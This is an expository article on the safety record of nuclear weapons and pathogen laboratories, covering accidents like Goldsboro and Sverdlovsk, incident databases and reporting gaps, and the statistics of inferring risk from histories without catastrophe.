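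According to the Pentagon, none of the 32 accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In at least ten of them, the conventional explosive in a weapon or its components went off. The bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968 caused the worst contamination. At Palomares, two bombs blew apart when they hit the ground, and the Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation back to the United States.

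The early accidents are weak evidence that the bombs were safe. Until the late 1950s, crews inserted the capsule of nuclear material into most bombs only when they needed it, and a bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion without its capsule. In 12 of the first 13 accidents on the list, the capsule was absent, a dummy or outside the weapon. To have weapons ready at once, the military then introduced *sealed-pit* weapons, which had the nuclear material permanently inside. In August 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion in a sealed-pit weapon "approaches zero".

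### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two sealed-pit hydrogen bombs lost its right wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight crew survived. Each bomb had a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

To drop such a bomb deliberately, the crew would set a switch from "safe" to "arm" and use a cord that ran to the cockpit to pull a pin out of each bomb. As the bomb left the aircraft, its generator would supply power. Pressure switches would then check its height, a parachute would open, and a timer would start the batteries. On impact, a crush switch would send the signal to fire.

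As the B-52 twisted apart, a cord pulled the pin from one bomb. All the later steps followed, ending with a firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. The arming switch was still at "safe", so the signal did not reach the detonators. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later counted four safety mechanisms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), one did not work in the air and the crash had defeated two others, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch".

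The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "arm" but also broke the contacts inside the switch. A part of the bomb that contained uranium sank so deep into waterlogged farmland that nobody recovered it, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone digging there.

The safeguards arguably worked, since the switch did what its designers intended, but Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, gives reasons to doubt that the margin was comfortable. In an internal film, Sandia's engineers mentioned about 30 other incidents in which the same kind of switch had moved by accident. The other safeguards were vulnerable to a common-cause failure because they all relied on the assumption that a bomb would leave its aircraft in this way only if the crew had decided to drop it. A single broken wing reproduced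 the conditions of a deliberate drop closely enough to defeat them all.

### Safer weapons and coded locks

Engineers addressed the problem in several ways, including *one-point safety*. The conventional explosive surrounding the nuclear material must detonate at many points almost simultaneously to compress it. In a one-point-safe weapon, a bullet or fire that sets off the explosive at a single point will almost certainly produce no significant nuclear yield. One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was a proper firing signal.

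*Strong links* and *weak links* deal with such signals. A strong link is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators until it receives a distinctive signal that a short circuit or lightning strike is unlikely to imitate. It is built to survive a crash or fire. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to work, and it is designed to fail early. In a fire, the weak link should fail while the strong link still holds, after which the weapon cannot work. Sandia designed the first strong links in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013).

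The U.S. Department of Defense requires these designs to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in each accident. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear detonation are far too few to confirm odds of one in a million, so engineers have to show from a weapon's design that it meets the limits. When Sandia reviewed the older weapons in the mid-1970s, it could not even calculate how unsafe they were in some kinds of accident.

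In 1974 the Sandia laboratory called for the retirement or modification of seven types of air-delivered weapon. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual replacement would do, because no accidental detonation had happened so far. Sandia's experts were disturbed that officials treated this record as proof of safety. The National Security Archive (2022) describes how Pentagon officials reacted angrily when Sandia showed them weapon parts that it had burned and crushed in tests. The Pentagon accepted the laboratory's recommendations in principle in 1979. The defence secretary did not stop the loading of one suspect type of missile onto bombers on alert until 1990, after press reports and pressure from Congress.

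Preventing unauthorised launches requires different measures. In 1961 Sandia recommended that no one ever be alone with a weapon and that weapons have coded locks. These locks, called *permissive action links*, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code held by higher authority. The first ones were fitted to weapons based overseas. Later reviews still found gaps. For example, a knowledgeable crew member could have launched one type of Polaris submarine missile by tampering with its circuits, and the changes to prevent this cost the Navy millions of dollars.

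Before such locks were common, whether a nuclear weapon was used depended heavily on which people were present. On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which had been out of contact with Moscow for days. By most accounts her captain believed that war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, persuaded him to surface instead.

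### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the leader orders it and never work otherwise, a formulation Wellerstein credits to the journalist Eric Schlosser. The two demands conflict because most protections against accidental use can also block or delay a genuine order. The separate capsule was an excellent safeguard, but the military gave it up for readiness. The Navy long had the commander keep a removable part for its shipboard weapons, but judged this too slow for submarine missiles.

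The people responsible knew they were trading some safety for readiness. Sandia's 1959 study called safety "a matter of playing percentages". In the same month General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, wrote that safety had to be balanced against reliability and quick reaction. Airborne alert, which kept armed bombers constantly in the air, made the same trade-off. It made a surprise attack on the bombers less likely to succeed but exposed many more weapons to crashes. The Air Force ended it in 1968, partly because of Palomares and Thule, but also because it was expensive and long-range missiles had made it less necessary.

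Sandia Lab News describes strong links as a way to make weapons safer without making them less reliable. Improvements like this are harder to find in the warning system, where every extra check uses up minutes. In the late 1970s American planners adopted an option to launch American missiles during an attack, before incoming missiles could destroy them. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that this weakened the older safeguard of waiting until an attack was confirmed.

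The Soviet Union had the opposite fear, that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could give any order. In the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation. If nuclear explosions occurred and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles. Blair was uneasy that so few people would hold that power in such a heavily automated system.

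## Pathogen laboratories and weapons programmes: accidents, escapes and missing data

People who work with pathogens prick themselves with needles, spill cultures and mislabel samples, usually without anyone falling ill. A disease caught this way is called a *laboratory-acquired infection*. A pathogen can also escape from the laboratory, for example in an infected worker, a drain or a parcel. The catastrophe in this field would be a pandemic that began with an escape. This may already have happened in 1977, though scientists still dispute how that pandemic started.

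Needlestick injuries in a laboratory are easier to hide than airline crashes. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who have searched journals, newspapers and government files.

### The 71 incidents

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents with pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Manheim and Lewis began with earlier reviews, press articles and official documents, then followed up the sources these cited, in a search they describe as non-systematic. The list starts in 1975, the year of the Biological Weapons Convention and roughly when modern laboratory safety began.

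They left out health workers who caught a disease while treating patients, accidents in diagnosing natural outbreaks, and unconfirmed exposures. They also left out infections that threaten few people beyond the victim, such as HIV from a mishandled specimen. They give brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, as an example of what they excluded, yet the list includes at least ten *Brucella* incidents.

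The entries also differ greatly in severity and kind. One is the influenza of 1977, which infected millions of people. Another is a Chicago laboratory's breach of the rules, which exposed no one. Several are outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease among cattle at Plum Island, a US research site, and a few are deliberate attacks. It is therefore hard to say what the total number of entries measures.

Manheim and Lewis call their list a lower bound, and expect it to be even less complete outside the United States. A worker who reports an accident may be blamed, the laboratory may lose its funding, and the government behind it may be embarrassed. Some people do not notice they have been infected until a routine blood test finds antibodies. At Boston University, three laboratory workers caught tularaemia, a serious bacterial disease, from a strain they had thought was harmless. The press took an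 interest because the university had delayed reporting the infections, and few outsiders would otherwise have heard of them.

Most of the 71 incidents happened in the United States, which does a great deal of this research but also has a freedom-of-information law that makes accident records easier to obtain. Many of the entries for 2003–2006 exist because a small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, asked universities for their accident records in those years, and only a fraction complied. The high number of entries may also partly reflect a real increase in accidents, because research on possible weapons expanded quickly after 2001.

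An academic review of infections at work included only three of the 71 incidents, which Manheim and Lewis take as a sign that most incidents never reach the medical literature. This comparison is too harsh, because the review covered only American workplaces from 2006 to 2015. Roughly two dozen of the 71 incidents fall within those limits, and some of those infected no one, but three is still poor coverage.

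An anonymous survey of laboratory workers in Belgium provides better evidence of under-reporting. Only three laboratory infections from 2007–2012 were publicly known, but the survey found 74 to 95 more, of which 19 to 26 involved dangerous pathogens such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. Workers may have misremembered where they caught an infection, and the survey included hospital laboratories. Even so, it suggests that only about one infection in thirty was publicly known.

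### What the 309 cases are

The most widely cited recent figures come from *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), which reports 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes the 309 as incidents that include escapes, but the 2023 paper counts 16 escapes separately.

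Half of the 309 people had *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. One outbreak across 38 US states accounted for 109 of them, mostly students in microbiology classes and hospital laboratory staff. Meningococcal bacteria caused three of the deaths, and plague caused two. Ebola, *Salmonella* and the agent of mad cow disease caused one each.

Blacksell and colleagues trace 69% of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. That figure depends heavily on *Salmonella* Typhimurium, because they put 150 of its 154 cases in this category. Among the remaining 155 people, the share is about 41%. The category includes suspected breaches as well as proven ones. An older review, which Manheim and Lewis quote, found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. Both findings could be fair, because an investigator who finds no direct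 cause, such as a broken flask, may still suspect poor technique.

Of the 16 escapes, 12 went beyond the laboratory's outer containment. Most infected few people or none. The main exception began in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which had used expired disinfectant. *Brucella* bacteria drifted out of the factory in the air and infected 10,528 people. That leak accounts for about 88% of all the infections in *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1974 to 2024. Because of it, China has 89% of the infections but only 4% of the incidents, so a ranking of countries by infections would mostly reflect this one leak.

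The totals also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, reports 712 infections from 2000 to 2024, about 400 more than the earlier study. At the earlier rate, the three extra years would have added only about 45 cases, so most of the increase must come from a different search or different inclusion rules.

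### Canada's mandatory reports

Canada has the best available figures on laboratory incidents. Any facility that handles pathogens of moderate risk or above needs a licence and must report incidents to the national public-health agency, which has run a reporting system since December 2015.

The agency received 928 reports from 2016 to 2022, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024). The agency ruled out 101 after investigation. Another 361 were confirmed exposures, in which at least one person came into contact with a pathogen or toxin or was close enough to risk infection. A further 355 were incidents without exposure, and most of the later ones involved a facility that had found or grown something its licence did not cover. The other 111 were notices about matters such as planned building changes.

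Two 2025 papers continue the series: *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, by Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, by Tran, Gauthier and colleagues.

| | Reports | Confirmed exposures | People exposed | Exposures per 1,000 licences per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | 928 | 361 | 781 | 53.1 |
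| 2023 | 207 | 63 | 85 | 59.6 |
| 2024 | 185 | 71 | 132 | 67.5 |

The 2024 rate is within the range that chance could produce around the average of the previous eight years, although the rise looks steady. Individual years vary much more. Facilities reported 42 exposures in 2017, 93 in 2018 and 39 in 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted laboratory work.

Few of these exposures led to illness. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,058 people exposed from 2016 to 2024, of whom 36 (3.4%) had a confirmed or suspected infection. That is about one infection a year for every 250 licences. Facilities rated the severity of their own accidents, and of the 361 exposures up to 2022 they rated two as major and none as catastrophic.

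Reporting is incomplete even where the law requires it. Nafees and colleagues mention an on-site inspection that uncovered unreported exposures from 2016 to 2023. The recorded causes also depend partly on the wording of the reporting form. "Human factors" rose from 13% of the causes cited in 2017 to 22% in 2018, the year the agency added examples of human factors to its questions.

The number of licences is also a crude measure of how much work people did. In 2023 private companies held half the licences but reported four of the 63 incidents, while universities held a fifth of the licences and reported half the incidents. Companies may be more careful, handle pathogens less often or report a smaller share of their incidents. Licence counts cannot distinguish these explanations, but data on hours worked or samples handled could at least show whether companies handle pathogens less often.

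### The missing denominator elsewhere

The United States requires reports of releases of especially dangerous pathogens, called select agents. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 such reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to a second person. In 2010 about 10,600 people had permission to work with these agents. If that number was typical of the period, there was roughly one known infection per 6,800 person-years of work. This estimate counts people who handled a pathogen every day the same as those who hardly ever did.

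Nobody knows even how many pathogen laboratories there are worldwide, and there is no complete international register. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and level 4, the strictest, is for pathogens such as Ebola. Garbuglia and colleagues found counts of level-4 laboratories ranging from 43, by the World Health Organization, to 110. A 2023 count of 69 by King's College London included some still under construction. One study reports 3,515 level-3 laboratories in 149 countries.

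Canadian data therefore provide a usable human baseline for the rate of laboratory exposures, and United States data provide a rough one for infections. There is no such rate for escapes, because the count of escapes is incomplete and would have to be divided by the amount of work done with each pathogen, which no one records.

### Weapons programmes and the Sverdlovsk leak

Secrecy is greatest in weapons programmes. Between 1943 and 1969 the American programme had 423 infections, which became public through a paper published in 2004. Three workers at its main site, Fort Detrick in Maryland, died of infections in 1951, 1959 and 1964, and the Army disclosed the deaths only under pressure from Congress. Many of the infections happened before vaccines and modern safety equipment were in regular use, so the rate would probably be lower today. But even a democracy took decades to disclose its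 accidents, so the absence of reports from other countries' programmes is weak evidence that those programmes had no accidents.

The best-documented accident in such a programme since 1975 happened at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979. Workers at a plant preparing anthrax for missiles removed a filter for cleaning. Because of a miscommunication, nobody replaced it properly, and anthrax escaped into the air. It killed dozens of people who had never been inside the plant, though the exact toll is uncertain. The figure quoted earlier is 68, while Manheim and Lewis give "100+", which comes from the memoir of a defector who had run the Soviet programme.

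An earlier Soviet accident came closer to causing an epidemic because it involved smallpox, which, unlike anthrax, spreads readily between people. According to an account that Manheim and Lewis cite, a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea in 1971 infected people on a nearby ship, who took the disease ashore. To stop the outbreak, the authorities quarantined thousands of people, closed a city to traffic and vaccinated more than 50,000 people.

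### The influenza of 1977 and the SARS escapes

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared that was nearly the same as a strain from 1950. Influenza viruses change as they spread, so this one had probably been frozen for most of the 27 years in between. It infected millions of people worldwide. Most people older than about 20 had some immunity from exposure to similar strains when young, which limited the harm.

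Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action introduced the virus, but they do not know which action. A laboratory may have released it by accident, or a vaccine trial may have used live virus that its makers had not weakened enough, as Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues hypothesise. Manheim and Lewis also consider deliberate release a reasonable theory. If the vaccine explanation is right, laboratory containment did not fail, because doctors gave people the virus on purpose, believing it was safe. Whether the cause was a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, the error that led to the worldwide epidemic was probably an ordinary one.

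SARS, a severe respiratory disease, killed hundreds of people in 2003 before health authorities stopped the outbreak. The virus then escaped from laboratories in three places within nine months.

- In Singapore, in August 2003, a student working on West Nile virus caught SARS because the virus had contaminated his sample. Investigators found poor training and poor record-keeping.
- In Taiwan, in December 2003, a researcher at a military institute caught it, although the laboratory was at the strictest biosafety level.
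- In Beijing, in April 2004, two researchers caught it and infected others before anyone recognised the disease. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases in all and 747 people exposed.

The Singapore and Taiwan infections did not spread, but in Beijing the mother of one researcher died. She is not among the eight deaths that Blacksell and colleagues report, because they count only people who caught a disease in a laboratory. Their figure therefore leaves out deaths from infections that spread beyond the laboratory, which matter most to people who don't work in one.

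It is still unresolved whether COVID-19 came from a natural source in animals or from a laboratory accident. A laboratory origin would add to the record one accident that killed more people than all the other known ones combined.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted envelopes of anthrax spores to American politicians and others. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. Manheim and Lewis report that the sender was later determined to be a researcher in the US biodefence programme, who had stolen the anthrax from the laboratory where he worked. No court tested that conclusion, because he died before prosecutors could charge him.

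Safeguards against accidents would not have prevented the attack, because the man investigators identified had permission to be there and knew what he was doing. Outsiders have found such attacks much harder. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups, but its 1993 anthrax attack in Tokyo harmed no one. Investigators learned of the attempt only after the cult had killed people with a chemical weapon. Manheim and Lewis conclude that a large biodefence programme might increase the risk of terrorism more than it reduces it, because it trains people and gives them access. One insider attack that killed five people is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

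### Why similar mistakes end so differently

Small errors are common because laboratory work involves many small manual steps. In experiments that Garbuglia and colleagues cite, people using pipettes made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps, depending partly on their experience. At that rate, someone who performs 500 steps a day would make an error at least every other day on average. Nearly all of these errors are harmless because gloves and cabinets stop the pathogen, the dose is too small, or treatment comes in time. Luck also matters. In 2004, a researcher in Russia died after being pricked by a needle carrying Ebola, while a researcher at Fort Detrick was pricked by another and did not become infected.

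If an infection does take hold, its consequences depend mainly on how many other people each patient infects. Call the average R. When R is below 1, an outbreak that begins with one person has an expected total size of

1 / (1 − R)

If each case infects R others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person infects an average of two people in total when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9, counting the first. For anthrax, R is close to zero, so the number of victims is roughly the number who breathed in the spores. When R is above 1, there is no such limit. If R is 2 and nothing slows the disease, the tenth round of infections would average about a thousand new cases, and the twentieth about a million.

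A single escape can still die out by chance, because the first patient may infect nobody. If infections are random and R is 2, the outbreak dies out by chance about one time in five. This is more likely for a disease like SARS, in which most patients infect no one and a few infect many. That may be why two of the three SARS escapes stopped at one person. Health authorities can also bring R below 1 by finding and isolating contacts, as long as they notice the outbreak early. One researcher quoted by Manheim and Lewis guessed that if an avian influenza virus able to spread between people escaped into the community, it would start a pandemic perhaps 15% of the time. He based this partly on the simulations by Merler and colleagues, and there is no real escape to check it against.

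The danger of an accident also depends on how many people are immune to the pathogen. In 2004 and 2005 a company sent kits to thousands of laboratories to test whether they could identify influenza strains. The kits should have contained a harmless strain, but they contained the virus that caused the 1957 pandemic, to which most younger people presumably had no immunity. No one was infected. The same packing error with *Salmonella* might only have made some technicians ill for a week.

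Deaths and outbreaks therefore need separate analysis. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, by Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, models them separately for 1,126 incidents. Fewer mistakes in laboratories that hold contagious viruses would make a pandemic less likely, but most recorded mistakes happened elsewhere. If teaching and hospital laboratories had prevented every *Salmonella* infection since 2000, the 309 cases would fall by more than half, but the chance of a pandemic would hardly change.

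## What a record with few or no catastrophes can prove

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In those 77 years there has been no known accidental nuclear war. A short calculation shows which failure rates this record rules out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they keep is therefore the solution of

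(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n. If each of the 77 years without an accidental nuclear war counts as one trial, the upper limit on the yearly chance of such a war is 3/77, or about 3.9%. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next hundred years would be 98%.

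The 3.9% figure is an upper bound on the annual risk of accidental nuclear war, not an estimate of it. An annual risk of 0.9% would produce 77 years without such a war half the time, and a risk of one in a million would nearly always do so. The record is good evidence against a rate of about one war every twenty years, but very weak evidence for choosing between one a century and one every ten thousand years.

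The fatal accident rate in aviation can be estimated much more precisely because there are so many flights. Based on the roughly 31 fatal accidents of 2021–2025, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 8.2 million flights to one per 3.9 million, about a factor of two.

That precision applies only to accidents that happen to one aircraft at a time. For a failure of the whole fleet, such as a faulty software update that disabled the world's airliners on the same afternoon, each year is only one trial. No such failure has happened in the 67 years since Boeing's accident statistics began, so by the rule of three we can conclude only that the yearly chance is below 4.5%, a limit no tighter than the nuclear one. Anyone who thinks such a failure is much less likely is relying on knowledge of how aircraft work and how airlines install updates.

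In the nuclear case, counting alarms instead of years adds no information about the yearly risk. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives yearly counts of the lowest level of American missile alarm, the Missile Display Conference, which total 999 from 1977 to 1983. None led to a launch, so by the rule of three the chance that any one alarm does so is below about 0.3%. There were 143 of these alarms in an average year, and 143 times 0.3% is 43% a year, the same limit the rule of three gives for seven years without a launch.

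For pathogens, it is hard to tell whether the count is zero. If no laboratory accident has started a pandemic since 1975, the limit is 5.9% a year. If the 1977 influenza pandemic came from one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the limit rises to 9.3%. If COVID-19 did too, the limit is about 12%. Settling the origin of those two pandemics would therefore change the limit more than collecting more needlestick reports would.

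These limits assume that the risk is the same in every trial. For nuclear command this is false, since October 1962 was more dangerous than October 1996. The rule still gives a fair idea of the average risk over the 77 years, but it works as a forecast only if the coming years resemble the past ones.

### How a starting estimate changes the answer

To say how probable a rate is, we have to start with how probable it was before the evidence came in, which Bayesian statisticians call a *prior*. The rule of three uses no prior, so its result does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3.9%.

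A simple family of priors shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 1/m for the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war, and holds it about as firmly as *m* years of experience would justify. (The prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and m − 1.) After *n* years without a war, the estimate becomes

1 / (m + n)

| Starting estimate, per year | Estimate after 77 clean years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
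|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% | 56% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.56% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 9% |

The person in the first row starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and ends up almost in agreement with the person who began at 10%, because 77 clean years outweigh weakly held pessimism. The optimist's estimate, in the last row, has hardly changed. The record has narrowed the disagreement from 500 to 1 to about 14 to 1, and the remaining gap comes entirely from the beliefs people started with.

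The century figures are lower than a constant rate would imply (at a steady 1.3% a year, the chance would be over 70%). This is because each row allows for many possible rates, and the very low ones account for much of the chance of another peaceful century. Under the first row's assumptions, someone with no other information would see a roughly even chance that a period of any length without a catastrophe will be followed by another of the same length.

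### Near misses as evidence

Although there has never been an accidental nuclear war, analysts can count some of the events that would have to come before one. They can divide the path to war into steps, use historical counts to estimate how often the early steps happen, and guess only about the later ones.

In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), the Stanford engineering professor Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk of nuclear war from a crisis over Cuba in four steps: an event occurs that could start a crisis, it grows into a major crisis, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the war becomes full-scale. He found three such events in the fifty years from 1960 to 2010, or 6% a year. He put the chance that an event grows into a major crisis at one in three, and the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50%. Multiplying these gives 0.2% to 1% a year for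 nuclear use. His range for full-scale war is 0.02% to 0.5% a year, which implies another 10 to 50% for the last step.

Only the 6% comes from a count, and only three events were counted. Hellman based the 10 to 50% on a study of the Cuban missile crisis and on what its participants said afterwards. He considered just one way deterrence could fail, so he regards the result as only part of the total risk. Elsewhere he puts the risk from all causes at around 1% a year. At that rate, he points out, a child with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a less than even chance of avoiding a nuclear war. He thinks even a crude estimate is useful because it is enough to distinguish an acceptable rate, such as one in a hundred million, from an unacceptable one, such as 1%.

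Barrett and colleagues considered a narrower event, in which American or Russian leaders launch missiles because they wrongly believe an attack is under way. They drew a fault tree of the ways this could happen and gave most of its inputs a range instead of a single value.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
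| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Missile Display Conferences | 43 to 255 a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | 0 or 2 a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm | Any value possible at first, then lowered for each alarm without a launch | No launch has ever happened |

A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of inputs and calculated the yearly risk for each. The average was 2%, the median 0.9%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. In a second version, where leaders never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the average was 1%, the median 0.3%, and the middle 90% ran from 0.001% to 5%.

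In the main version, the chance of war over a century ranges from 2% to near certainty. Conn (2016) writes in *Accidental Nuclear War*, a timeline of close calls, that an accident is "bound to occur eventually". That is true at any constant rate above zero, but the average wait would be 5,000 years at the bottom of the range and about 14 years at the top.

The weakest input is the probability that a leader decides to launch. Barrett and colleagues know of only one false alarm that made a leader explicitly consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. If we start by treating every probability of a launch as equally likely, one leader's decision not to launch gives an estimate of one in three for the next such alarm. That figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, and very few people who know the 1995 case would put it that high. The false-alarm counts are also old, because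 NORAD has released none since the mid-1980s, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the Soviet and Russian systems behaved like the American one.

When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer serious false alarms in their model, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. Every alarm is a chance of disaster, but every alarm that officers dismiss is also evidence that they will dismiss the next one. A record with fewer alarms therefore gives less reason to trust the officers.

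About half of the modelled risk comes from crises, even though the inputs imply that a crisis is in progress less than 0.2% of the time. Decades of calm are therefore weak evidence of safety during the few weeks when war is most likely. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely more on the ranges and general patterns than on the specific values. One such pattern is that more time to decide lowers the risk. In the model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

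### Whether the danger has fallen

There are reasons to think the risk of accidental nuclear war has declined, although a constant rate is a convenient assumption. Peter Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, lists ten incidents that he thinks had some real chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. They were most frequent in the 1960s, and he finds none after 1995. Several were computer errors or misread signals, which better technology should make rarer. The world's stock of nuclear weapons had also dropped from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, and relations between the great powers had improved since the Cold War, though Wildeford thought this might be reversing.

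He put the chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032 at about 28%, and the chance that an incident leads to a nuclear exchange at about 5%. The product is 1.4%, which he gives as about 2% for the decade. The 5% comes from the same kind of Bayesian calculation as the table above, with a starting estimate of 10% and ten incidents that did not escalate. A commenter, NunoSempere, thought 10% was rather high. Starting at 1% instead lowers the result from 5% to 0.9%.

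Another commenter, oeg, doubted the trend itself, because undisclosed close calls could change it greatly. Six of the ten incidents were mainly American, three were Soviet or Russian, and one involved both countries. The other nuclear states contributed none, which oeg found hard to believe. The United States also generally declassifies documents only after 25 years, so in 2022 documents from after 1997 were generally still classified. The last incident on Wildeford's list is from 1995, and the lack of later ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

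The delay cannot explain everything. The 1995 alarm became public almost at once, and the fall between the 1960s and the 1980s is well within the period covered by released files. But mistakes with nuclear weapons continued. Barrett and colleagues mention an American flight in 2007 that unintentionally carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and a day in 2010 when controllers lost contact with 50 missiles for 45 minutes. A third commenter, abukeki, argued that China's move towards launching on warning raises the risk by at least half. So the risk per year is probably lower than in the early 1960s, but the evidence for a further fall since 1995 is thin.

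Undisclosed near misses also affect the estimate, though not in proportion to their number. If there had really been 100 incidents like Wildeford's ten, incidents would be ten times as frequent, but 100 of them without a war would lower the chance of escalation from 5% to 0.9%. The yearly risk would be a little less than twice as high. This assumes that the hidden incidents were about as serious as the known ones. If governments hide the worst ones most carefully, the true risk could be higher.

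Forecasts that include deliberate war are generally higher than Wildeford's figure for accidents. He combined his own estimates with averages of expert forecasts and put the chance of any nuclear exchange in the decade at about 6%. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on earlier questions, gave 1%. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, was much more pessimistic. He compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With a six-chambered revolver, these risks would be about 1% and 17% a year.

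The absence of a catastrophe will not settle these disagreements quickly. The chance of reaching 2045 without such a catastrophe is 95% by the experts' estimate and 99% by the superforecasters'. Even Hellman's wartime figure implies a 58% chance of three years without a catastrophe.

### Histories that leave nobody to record them

Some people think a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety than these calculations suggest. If a catastrophe would have killed everyone, anybody who looks back will find that it never happened, however likely it was. This observation selection effect creates a blind spot that Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called the *anthropic shadow*. They wrote mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions.

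Their basic argument needs two numbers. Let *P* be the probability that a disaster happened in some period, and *Q* the probability that such a disaster would leave no observers. Among all the possible histories that still contain observers, the share with a disaster in them is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 90%, the share is 9%. Survivors who treated their own past as a fair sample would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than five. As Q approaches 100%, the record becomes useless for estimating the risk.

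For accidental nuclear war the effect is much smaller, because Q, the chance that a war leaves no observers, is probably low. A large nuclear war could kill most of the people in the countries involved and cause famine elsewhere, but some people would very likely survive. If Q is 10% and P, the chance of a war, is 50%, observers would find a war in 47% of the histories they survive, which is close to the true 50%. A laboratory pandemic would leave even more survivors, and air crashes do not threaten the existence of observers.

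Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), rejects the idea that the shadow biases estimates of risk even when a disaster would kill everyone. The argument is that survival is itself evidence. If a disaster would certainly kill everyone, humanity would have a 4% chance of lasting 77 years at a yearly risk of 4%, and a 93% chance at a yearly risk of 0.1%. Surviving that long therefore favours the lower risk by about 21 to 1, exactly as it would if we had watched from another planet. The shadow appears only if one assumes survival before asking what the record adds.

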